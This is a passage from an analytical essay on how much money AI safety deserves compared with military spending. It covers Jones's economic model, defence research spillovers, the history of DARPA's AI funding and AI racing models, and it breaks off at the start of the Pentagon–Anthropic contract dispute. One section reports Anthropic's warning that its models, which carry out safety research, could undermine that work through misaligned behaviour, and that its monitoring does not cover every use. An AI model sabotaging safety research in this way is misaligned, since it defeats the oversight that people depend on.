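The main objection to the second step is that a budget should depend on how much danger an extra dollar removes. A country facing two equal threats should spend nearly everything on one if spending can't reduce the other. Readers of the draft pointed out that an army can buy more of what it already has, while nobody has a list of purchases that would make AI safe. One reader added that only concrete plans can be turned into a budget.

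The author answers with the analogy of a country whose enemies develop swarms of drones that cheaply destroy its tanks and ships. Every defence the country tries fails, and its experts disagree about what to do next, but few people would conclude that it should cut its military budget a hundredfold. It would pay for many lines of research in the hope that one worked.

The same reply can be put in terms of probability. If there is a 50% chance that safety spending works about as well as military spending and a 50% chance that it achieves nothing, its expected benefit is half that of military spending. That might justify a safety budget half the size of the military budget, but not one 8,000 times smaller. The author also considers a much worse case, in which spending 10% more on the military cuts military risk by 10%, while spending 10% more on AI safety cuts AI risk by only 0.1%. If those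 percentages held for larger budgets too and the two risks were equal, it would still be justified to spend a hundredth as much on AI safety as on the military, or $8 billion a year.

This reply works against the objection that safety money might be useless, but less well against the objection that it might do harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. Suppose $1 billion has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and otherwise does nothing. The expected cut is 0.05 points. If there is also a 30% chance that the money raises the risk by 0.1 points, the expected cut falls to 0.02 points, and slightly more pessimistic assumptions would make it negative.

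The author answers that the safety field is so small that new money changes it far more than it changes AI development. Adding $1 billion to each would have multiplied alignment funding of $0.1–0.2 billion at least sixfold, while raising capability spending, which the author puts at $200–600 billion, by at most half a percent. Safety funding, broadly defined, is roughly $3 billion worldwide in 2026, so the same $1 billion would increase it by about a third, still a much larger proportional increase than on the capability side. But the argument assumes that safety research helps capability only in proportion to its cost, and a single safety technique that made models much easier to sell could help capability far more.

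The letter gives a good reason to doubt that the right sum is close to zero, but it doesn't show that the sum is anywhere near $800 billion. Finding the right sum requires estimating how much risk the money would remove.

### Jones's economic model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tried to calculate the right amount with methods that governments already use for road safety and pollution. US agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

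In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and either kills everyone or passes. Spending more lowers the chance of extinction but leaves less to enjoy in the meantime. The person cares only about their own life and gives no weight to future generations. The best choice is to keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in extra safety as it would have been in consumption, which leads to this equation:

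*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

For a quick estimate, Jones assumes a 1% risk and values a life at 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The assumed effectiveness of spending is 0.01, so 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8% of GDP.

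The full calculation adds a limit on how much of the risk spending can remove. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would halve the removable part, cutting the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years, and the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year until then, or about 1.6 years' worth of GDP in all. That would cut the removable part by two thirds and leave a total risk of 0.67%.

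| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| The person also values one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

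Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third, it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

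### A mismatch in the costs

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. At that value, removing the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, or a little more than a year's GDP per capita. Yet in the model, people pay 1.6 years' GDP to remove a third of the risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The calculation uses ten years of payments to estimate the reduction in risk. It then compares one period's income with a life valued in single years of consumption, although each period lasts ten years. As a result, it weighs the benefit of ten years' spending against the cost of one year's.

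Counting all ten years of costs has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. A 1% risk then justifies no spending, the result Jones reports for a 0.1% risk. A 5% risk gives the table's result for 0.5%, which is 8.3% of GDP a year. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The quick estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or around $56 billion a year for the United States.

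The case for spending much more than today therefore holds for anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, but not for everyone who thinks the risk is 1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.1% falls just short of the threshold, though it covers the whole century and a less deadly catastrophe. Jones told an audience in August 2025 that it was "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year. On the corrected baseline, justifying that amount also requires a risk of about 2.4%, or spending that works better than assumed.

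### Altruism and the thousandfold claim

A follow-up to the paper drops the assumption that people are purely selfish. Countries already give up some consumption to save strangers' lives through foreign aid. Reducing the risk of extinction would also protect about 8 billion strangers, so a country that pays for life-saving aid should be willing to spend more on AI safety than its own citizens' survival would justify. Using only the part of aid budgets meant to save lives, the follow-up raises the quick estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. This modest altruism would also roughly double a lower starting estimate, so the result still depends heavily on which estimate is used.

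Growiec and Prettner reached an even larger figure with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They estimated the share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to make a very productive form of AI completely safe. Even at a risk of about 1%, that share was at least 10%. No amount of research funding can guarantee safety, so the figure is an upper limit on what safety could be worth rather than a budget.

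*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), makes the boldest claim based on this work. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000. The post takes Jones's results to mean that the United States should spend $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, which is about 3,000 to 15,000 times the just over $100 million spent on safety worldwide in 2024.

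Both the funding figure and the target in this calculation need changing. The $100 million is too low even for 2024, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million, and it leaves out what AI companies spend. The same targets would be about 100 to 500 times the roughly $3 billion in funding for 2026. With the corrected quick estimate of $56 billion as the target, the multiple falls to about 19. That would still be a very large shortfall, but it assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, which nobody has measured.

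A different objection, made in a reply to the post, was that paying up to $10 million to save a life from AI is hard to justify when charities recommended by GiveWell can save one for around $5,000. But the $10 million is what Americans are willing to pay for their own safety, while the $5,000 is what it costs to save someone in a poor country. The comparison matters to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but much less to a government deciding how to protect its own citizens.

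### The unknown return

The model's critics doubt the assumed return on spending, though few dispute that avoiding a small chance of extinction would be worth a lot. In a slide on the quick estimate, Lashkari put two question marks over the effectiveness of 0.01. Lashkari also questioned whether safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build AI. A reader of the forum post worried that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because people in the field often accuse one another of increasing the danger.

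Jones shows that the best amount to spend depends heavily on how effective the spending is. If it were five times less effective than in the baseline, the best amount would be zero, even before correcting the costs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give the exact right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier, another economist, tests the argument against asteroid defence, which governments already fund. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on it, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She estimates that the spending reduced the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by about 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people at risk, the country paid about $0.75 million for each life it could expect to save, a tenth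 of the value in Jones's model.

This suggests that governments will pay much less than the model recommends, though it does not prove that $0.75 million is the right value, and Chevalier accepts that society should invest heavily in reducing the risk from AI. One reason governments will pay less is that a country which deflects an asteroid protects everyone, so other countries can let it pay. AI safety research has the same problem. Its results are also less certain than those of asteroid deflection, where engineers know what the task involves and can test whether they have done it.

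### People, computing and ideas

No study has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The next best evidence is about what limits the field's growth, because more funding does little if the field lacks something money cannot buy.

Coefficient Giving lacks people to run projects and assess grants, and it expects to keep rejecting even good proposals so that it can concentrate on the most important ones. An extra dollar given to it today might therefore go unspent for some time. It could do more good if given to another funder with time to assess more proposals, or if used to pay for more grantmakers.

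A shortage of people can also be partly due to a lack of money. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talented staff, and it is looking for people at the leading AI companies who would start new safety organisations. Raising salaries to hire more people gets expensive. Suppose a laboratory pays ten researchers $200,000 each and has to raise everyone's pay to $300,000 to attract five more. Its wage bill would more than double, from $2 million to $4.5 million, to employ 50% more researchers, so each new researcher would add $500,000.

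Coefficient Giving argues that money received now is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations take time to grow. If that is right, the field's capacity to use money depends partly on past funding, and a low capacity today is a poor guide to how much it could use in 2028.

Computing is easier to buy than experience. Coefficient Giving wants grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, among other things, and OpenAI's superalignment team complained of having too few chips. Inside a company, though, extra computing for safety has to be taken from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety, with most of the shift early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%,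 or from 25% to 14% if the starting chance is lower. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

Gan stresses that these results come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, so it cannot show that the research works. It is more useful for deciding when to do the research, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. According to Gan, one leading company's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, the model's results suggest that the computing for safety research should come from capability research.

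A shortage of ideas is the hardest of these limits to judge. Coefficient Giving sees no lack of promising projects, and one supporter of the draft letter thought it would be easy to spend $1 billion on better tests and interpretability alone. But funders call a project promising before anyone knows its results. The field could have hundreds of good experiments to run and still lack an idea that would keep a superintelligent system under control.

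### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI systems can do the research, the shortage of people may matter less, because a funder could buy computing time instead of waiting for new researchers to train. There is good evidence that this already works for capabilities research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

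Safety research may benefit less than capability research from work done by AI systems. A capability researcher can often check an AI system's work by testing whether a model scores higher. It is harder to check a claim that a model has no hidden aims, especially if a similar model did the checking. In its stock market filing, Anthropic says its models increasingly carry out safety research and warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The company also admits that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models. Funders could therefore buy a great deal of research done by AI and still have too few people who can tell which results to trust.

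The same systems also shorten the time available. If 250 safety researchers have four years before a dangerous capability arrives, they can do 1,000 researcher-years of work. If AI doubles the pace of capability research, they have only two years. They can still do the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years if AI also doubles their pace, but only 650 if it makes them 30% faster. In that case, donors would have to fund about 50% more researchers to make up the difference.

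### More money and the same doubts

The rise in funding since 2024 should offer a test of what money achieves. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety are on course to grow about sixfold in two years. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

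Most of the extra money arrived too late to affect the review's result, so the result does not show that the money has achieved little. Coefficient Giving committed about a third of its expected 2026 total in August, after the date the review covers, and many of the largest grants run for several years. The grants also go mainly to organisations outside Anthropic, and their methods can make Anthropic's models safer only if the company adopts them. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so it could not trace the effect of any particular research.

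The review does not show what would have happened without the money, either. More capable models are harder to make safe, so safety research could have helped a good deal even as the remaining problem grew. Safety organisations such as METR also do useful work when they find weaknesses in a company's evidence.

The finding means that the present low risk may not last. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed a different part of the same company report. It agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A fairer test of the 2026 grants would be whether reviewers can show by 2028 that a much more capable model is safe for some reason other than its limited abilities. At the current pace of progress, such a model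 could arrive before the grants run out.

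## Whether defence money advances AI capability

Defence budgets probably have little effect on how capable the best AI models are, because companies now spend so much more on AI research and computing. This weakens the second argument based on the funding gap, which is that military money pushes AI capability ahead of AI safety. Armed forces did pay for much of the early AI research in the United States, and their budgets still affect how quickly they can use AI.

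### Three meanings of "ahead"

People who worry about something getting ahead in AI may mean any of these:

- AI systems become more capable faster than researchers learn to make them safe.
- AI changes warfare sooner than it changes civilian work such as medicine or accounting.
- One country overtakes another, either in the AI it can build or in what its armed forces can do with it.

Defence spending can advance the military use of AI, the capability of the best models, or a country's lead over its rivals, and a purchase that advances one may not advance the others. The guidance kits that the United States bought for Ukraine's drones advanced a military use of AI but probably did nothing for the most capable models, so a rise in drone spending is poor evidence that capability is advancing faster than safety. A company that invents a better way to train models raises capability, but its country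 may gain no lasting lead if foreign rivals copy the method.

### Military money in early AI research

AI research began with private money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that brought the first AI researchers together, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. Researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM did some of the earliest work. IBM's interest then declined, and around 1960 an internal report there recommended against broad support for AI.

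The armed forces were already paying for some of the most important projects. The Air Force funded nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and is regarded by many people as the first successful AI program. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a military-funded laboratory gave two young professors a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine to start an AI project in 1957.

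These projects were small until 1962, when DARPA, then called ARPA, opened an office for computing research. From the 1960s through the 1990s, the agency provided most of the country's support for AI research. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, justified the spending by saying AI was a key to better military command systems. For the first 10 to 15 years, though, researchers at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University could largely ignore immediate applications. The National Research Council found that federal money as a whole paid for the vast majority of university research in computing.

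The amounts were tiny by today's standards. One large MIT project spent less than $800,000 a year on AI, about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to software that could understand continuous speech. A Carnegie Mellon system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but people at DARPA and in the field disagreed about how the tests had been run. DARPA ended the programme without the planned second stage.

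The speech research still led to a commercial product. James and Janet Baker worked on a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon during the programme, continued the work at IBM and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, as part of a ten-year, $1 billion computing initiative, and Dragon received the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997, 26 years after DARPA's first speech programme began, the company released a program that could take ordinary dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

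This history is good evidence that military money can build a young field, especially because IBM was losing interest just before DARPA expanded its support. It does not establish what other funders would have done without DARPA. The National Research Council also relied partly on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, who had good reason to view DARPA favourably because it funded many of those centres.

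The money later came with more conditions. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited DOD to funding basic research with a direct and apparent military use. DARPA's funding for the three main universities barely fell, but it asked them for more reports and more tangible results. So the same budget could pay for quite different research, depending on what officials had to justify to Congress.

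DARPA's budget cannot explain much of AI's growth since the 1990s. In constant dollars, the agency received $3.35 billion in FY1996 and $3.32 billion in FY2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018). DARPA could have moved money from other subjects to AI, but even its entire budget would be small compared with what companies now invest in AI.

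### What defence research does to private research

Military research could also raise capability indirectly, by leading companies to do more research of their own. This effect is hard to measure because governments may favour industries that are already growing, where private research would rise even without public funding.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023) tried to get around this problem in *The intellectual spoils of war*, using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual companies in France. They used changes in each industry's predicted defence research funding rather than the government money it actually received. A war scare, for example, usually brings more research money to aircraft makers than to food companies, whatever either industry's own research plans. If private research rises after a predicted increase, the public money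 is a more plausible cause.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or company. The extra private research prompted by defence funding also raised productivity. For example, if the government spends $1 billion a year on research in an industry and companies spend $2 billion, another $100 million from the government would lead companies to add $100 million to $120 million.

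The estimate is an average across many industries and does not transfer well to AI. DOD requested $1.4 billion for software, integration and AI in FY2026, so a 10% increase would be $140 million. If companies spent $30 billion a year on AI research, a 5% to 6% increase in their spending would be $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, an implausible $11 to $13 for each extra defence dollar. A fixed percentage makes more sense where the government pays for a large share of an industry's research, and its share in AI is very small.

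Evidence over a longer period is less favourable to defence research. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined the major changes in congressional funding for research at DOD and four civilian agencies since the Second World War. They selected changes that were largely unexpected and had no obvious connection to the state of the economy, then tracked the results for up to 15 years.

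Fieldhouse and Mertens measured research as a stock of capital, which grows with new spending and shrinks as old knowledge loses its value. For each dollar that an increase in defence funding added to the military stock, the private stock was up to 85 cents higher after about five years. The private stock eventually fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. They found little evidence of a lasting rise in business productivity from defence funding, but estimated returns of 140% to 210% for civilian research.

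One possible reason is the kind of work DOD buys. When defence research spending rose by a dollar, up to 66 cents went to development, which turns existing knowledge into products, and relatively little went to basic research. Secrecy can also keep useful results from spreading. The FY2027 technology request is even less focused on basic research, since most of the money would pay for drones, data centres and logistics.

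The results may conflict less than they appear to. Moretti and colleagues compared industries and companies, while Fieldhouse and Mertens followed the whole American economy for longer. Companies could well do more research at first and less later. Fieldhouse and Mertens also accept that defence research may take more than 15 years to produce benefits. Dragon's dictation program, for example, would have fallen outside a 15-year window that began with DARPA's first speech programme. In either case, the studies give little reason to expect defence research money to cause a large, quick jump in AI capability.

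### Commercial spending and the $46 billion programme

In 1960 DOD accounted for 36% of the world's research and development spending. By 2024 its share was 3%, according to Paul Scharre's *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change* (2024). Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, led the group that drafted DOD's policy on autonomous weapons. He told senators that even if DOD tripled its research spending, 90% of innovation would still happen outside the defence sector.

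The imbalance is probably greater in AI. Bego reports that large American cloud companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres, computing and other infrastructure in 2025. DOD's $13.4 billion request for AI and autonomy in FY2026 was less than 5% of that. The comparison overstates companies' spending on capability, because the data centres also serve customers and do work unrelated to AI. But even if companies spent only a tenth of the $300 billion on making models more capable, that would be more than twenty times DOD's $1.4 billion request for software, integration and AI.

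The armed forces also get much of their AI by adapting existing commercial products. Bego describes how they fit language models into systems for analysing intelligence, commanding forces and choosing targets. DOD may pay well for this adaptation, but the company has usually paid to develop the underlying model, hoping to sell it to a wide range of customers.

The $46 billion computing programme would be DOD's best chance to influence capability directly. If Congress provided the money and DOD spent it evenly over four years, the programme would cost $11.5 billion a year, a little under 4% of what the cloud companies invested in 2025.

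The world's AI computing could grow by even less. If chipmakers were already selling everything they could make, DOD would get some of its chips by outbidding companies, so the total would grow by less than DOD bought. Many of the servers would also run existing models for staff officers and military commands instead of training better ones.

A budget of $11.5 billion a year would be large for a single AI developer, and a government that spent it all on one training effort might produce a model that rivals the best commercial ones. DOD's plan would instead spread the computing over many sites, and would probably do much more to help the armed forces use AI than to make AI more capable.

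### Testing the 1% claim

Scharre has argued for years that military AI spending is too small to count as an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that DOD spent $5 billion on AI research in FY2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025 Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1% of the defence budget.

Whether newer figures support or contradict this depends on what counts as AI. Besides the totals already discussed, DOD's FY2025 request included $3.2 billion for AI research and advanced command systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI and military leaders raise alarm bells on China’s growing dominance*. The shares below use defence totals of about $700 billion for FY2020, $900 billion for FY2025, $839 billion for FY2026 and $1,450 billion for FY2027.

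| Year | What counts as AI | Amount | Share of defence total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2020 | AI research, estimated | $5bn | 0.7% |
| FY2025 | Work that DOD labelled as AI, requested | $1.8bn | 0.2% |
| FY2025 | AI research and command systems, requested | $3.2bn | 0.4% |
| FY2025 | Full cost of programmes that use AI, requested | $20.9bn | 2.3% |
| FY2026 | Software, integration and AI, requested | $1.4bn | 0.2% |
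| FY2026 | AI and autonomy, requested | $13.4bn | 1.6% |
| FY2027 | AI software and infrastructure, requested | $53.4bn | 3.7% |
| FY2027 | Whole technology and autonomy section, requested | $102.5bn | 7.1% |

For FY2026, the middle estimate for military and intelligence AI together is $7.7 billion, or 0.9% of the defence total, so 1% is a reasonable round number. The exact share is uncertain because the US government has no standard way of reporting its funding for AI research. SCSP (2024), a think tank on technology competition, says late and irregular budgets make this problem worse.

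The FY2027 request would have made the 1% claim out of date. AI software and infrastructure alone would have taken nearly 4% of the total, although the share falls to about 0.9% if DOD spreads that money over four years. Congress has not provided the money, so 1% is still a fair description of what DOD can spend. That figure will probably still be about right in FY2027 if Congress extends FY2026 funding levels.

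Scharre's argument also depends on how fast total military spending grows. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rival countries at once. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 20% or 25%.

The United States would pass this test if Congress approved the whole FY2027 request, which is roughly 50% more than DOD had for FY2026, including the 2025 reconciliation money that DOD counted towards that year. AI software and infrastructure account for only about a tenth of the increase, so AI would not be the main reason. China would not pass on its official figures, which show its defence budget growing from $209 billion in 2021 to about $246.5 billion in 2025, or around 4% a year before inflation. Real Chinese spending is higher, but it would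 have to be growing much faster than the official budget for China to pass.

### Competing over adoption

Scharre thinks the United States and China are competing mainly over how well their armed forces adopt AI. Most new technology comes from companies, and both countries have excellent ones. Their forces can therefore start with similar tools, and the advantage goes to whichever learns to use them sooner. He told Rodriguez that finding the best use for a new technology matters more than getting it first, and that armies had to work out how to use tanks and aeroplanes as well as how to build them.

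The war in Ukraine supports this view. Ukraine sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats costing a few tens of millions. Both sides have also relied heavily on small commercial drones. Neither the boats nor the small drones depended on the world's most capable AI, and operators still control most of the drones remotely.

Adoption can also speed up without a bigger budget. Changing who may approve a purchase costs little and can get a commercial model to soldiers months earlier. Scharre (2026) noted that leaders of the Department of War had shown they were willing to disrupt its slow bureaucracy, and warned that AI assurance would have to catch up.

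But adoption also depends on spending, because armed forces need money to buy drones in large numbers, connect them to old radios and train people to use them. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group cannot equip many units on $226 million a year. Chinese forces may also have less access to commercial technology than American forces, since US export controls make the most advanced chips harder for Chinese buyers to get.

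### What defence money decides

Defence money currently matters little to the race between AI capability and safety. The middle estimate of DOD's AI spending in FY2026, $4.4 billion, is about what the large cloud companies spent in five days of 2025. If DOD had spent none of it, the best models would probably be almost as capable as they are now.

Strong evidence that private investment depended on military demand would change this answer. Bego argues that governments may feel pressure to support the AI market for strategic reasons if investors lose confidence, which could keep spending high for longer. If the cloud companies cut their investment by a fifth from its 2025 level, replacing it would cost a government $60 billion a year, about five times the yearly cost of the $46 billion programme. A smaller sum could have a larger effect if it persuaded private investors to stay.

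Defence money matters most for how quickly armed forces can use AI. Civilian customers have little reason to pay for software that picks targets or coordinates an attack by hundreds of drones, so without military buyers, much of it would not exist. DOD's $4.5 billion request for software that lets uncrewed systems work together could therefore speed up military use of AI significantly. Military and civilian uses do overlap somewhat, and Bego points out that the technology behind autonomous weapons could also help companies monitor remote oil and gas sites. Trials could show how much the military's development money adds by comparing software built for DOD with cheaply adapted commercial software. If both guided drones equally well, the size of the defence budget would matter much less.

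Whether defence money helps one country overtake another depends on what they are competing for. Private investment and access to chips matter far more than defence money in building the most capable models. Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad, so some of the benefit of American defence research may go to rivals.

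Defence money matters more for military strength, although a force that adopts AI badly can waste a large budget. The best test would be to compare what the American and Chinese forces can do several years after a large gap opens in their AI spending. If Congress funded most of the FY2027 request and the PLA kept pace on a few billion dollars a year, Scharre's view would look much stronger. If the PLA fell clearly behind, and export controls or poor training did not explain it, money would look more important than he suggests.

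## Whether military programmes weaken or support AI safety

Military programmes take little money from AI safety research, because the two mostly have different funders. They more clearly affect the rules and testing meant to keep AI safe. In 2026 DOD tried to shut out an AI company that would not lift two limits on military use. Less than a year earlier, DOD had ordered its weapons-testing office to cut staff by about half. DOD also pays for research on making AI reliable, but only some of it helps with the dangers of very advanced systems.

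### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Much of the theory behind the claim of rivalry goes back to a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

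A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, either can gain by lowering its own. A reduction of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to the team, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because disaster becomes slightly more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Both teams therefore keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

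For *n* teams, the safety level in this case is:

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, the teams take full precautions. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1.

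| Teams and enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk in this model. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. The risk falls when skill matters more than cutting precautions. For example, if capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, two fully hostile teams with no such information would take full precautions.

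Later models give different results on how information affects risk. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that rival states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may drastically reduce safety if they learn that they are close. In their model, public information is usually less risky than private information. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities also make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. If these models are right, the secrecy around intelligence and military AI could add to the danger.

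### When safer technology invites more risk

Better safety research should reduce the risk in a race between companies or states, but Robert Trager and four co-authors showed how competition can cancel the benefit. In their model, each competitor chooses among versions of a technology, and the versions that perform better are also more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the main result as risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks when an activity becomes safer.

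In a hypothetical example, a company can release a cautious or a bold version of its system, and a safety breakthrough then halves the risk of both.

| Version | Chance of winning the race | Risk of disaster before | Risk of disaster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 2% | 1% |
| Bold | 60% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose the company considers a disaster three times as bad as winning is good. Each version's score is then its chance of winning without a disaster, minus three times its risk of disaster. Before the breakthrough, the cautious version scores 0.33 and the bold version 0.24. Afterwards, the cautious version scores 0.37 and the bold version 0.42, so the company switches to the bold version, and the risk it creates rises from 2% to 5%.

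If a breakthrough cut every risk to a fifth, the company would release the bold version at a 2% risk, the same risk as before. Only a larger improvement would make the world safer. A reckless company would have released the bold version from the start, so halving the risk would take it from 10% to 5%. Safety research may therefore help most with the least careful developers, provided they use it.

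Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in risk very unlikely in practice, because it depends on restrictive assumptions. Competition is more likely to reduce the benefit of a safety improvement. The model also assumes that safety improvements do not help researchers build more powerful versions. If they did, the company would have another reason to take risks.

### What the models leave out about budgets

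Neither model contains a military budget or a safety budget. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team's capability is random, and teams give up safety for speed rather than for money. If defence spending raised every team's capability by the same amount, the risk would not change, because only the differences between teams decide who wins. Trager's model begins with a safety breakthrough and leaves out its cost. So neither model can show whether an extra $1 billion for drones would make AI more dangerous or whether the same amount for safety research would make it safer.

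Other models do include spending. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager co-wrote, models competitors who divide their money between safety and performance. It finds that subsidies for the more safety-conscious competitors do not reliably make the outcome safer, particularly when those competitors are only slightly more careful than the others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, argues that giving each company in the race more resources always speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If few companies are racing, they use some of the extra resources for safety and the chance of catastrophe falls, but above a certain number of companies, the extra resources raise it. According to the Harris School of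 Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, a cautious government project could also make the race safer by encouraging private companies to slow down.

These results give no general reason to think that military spending competes with safety spending. Defence contracts with a few AI companies could raise or lower the risk, and they are small compared with what the companies raise elsewhere. A government project would help only if it put safety before speed, and DOD designed its $46 billion computing plan for military users.

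### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence of conflict comes from a dispute over contract terms. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with DOD worth up to $200 million. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

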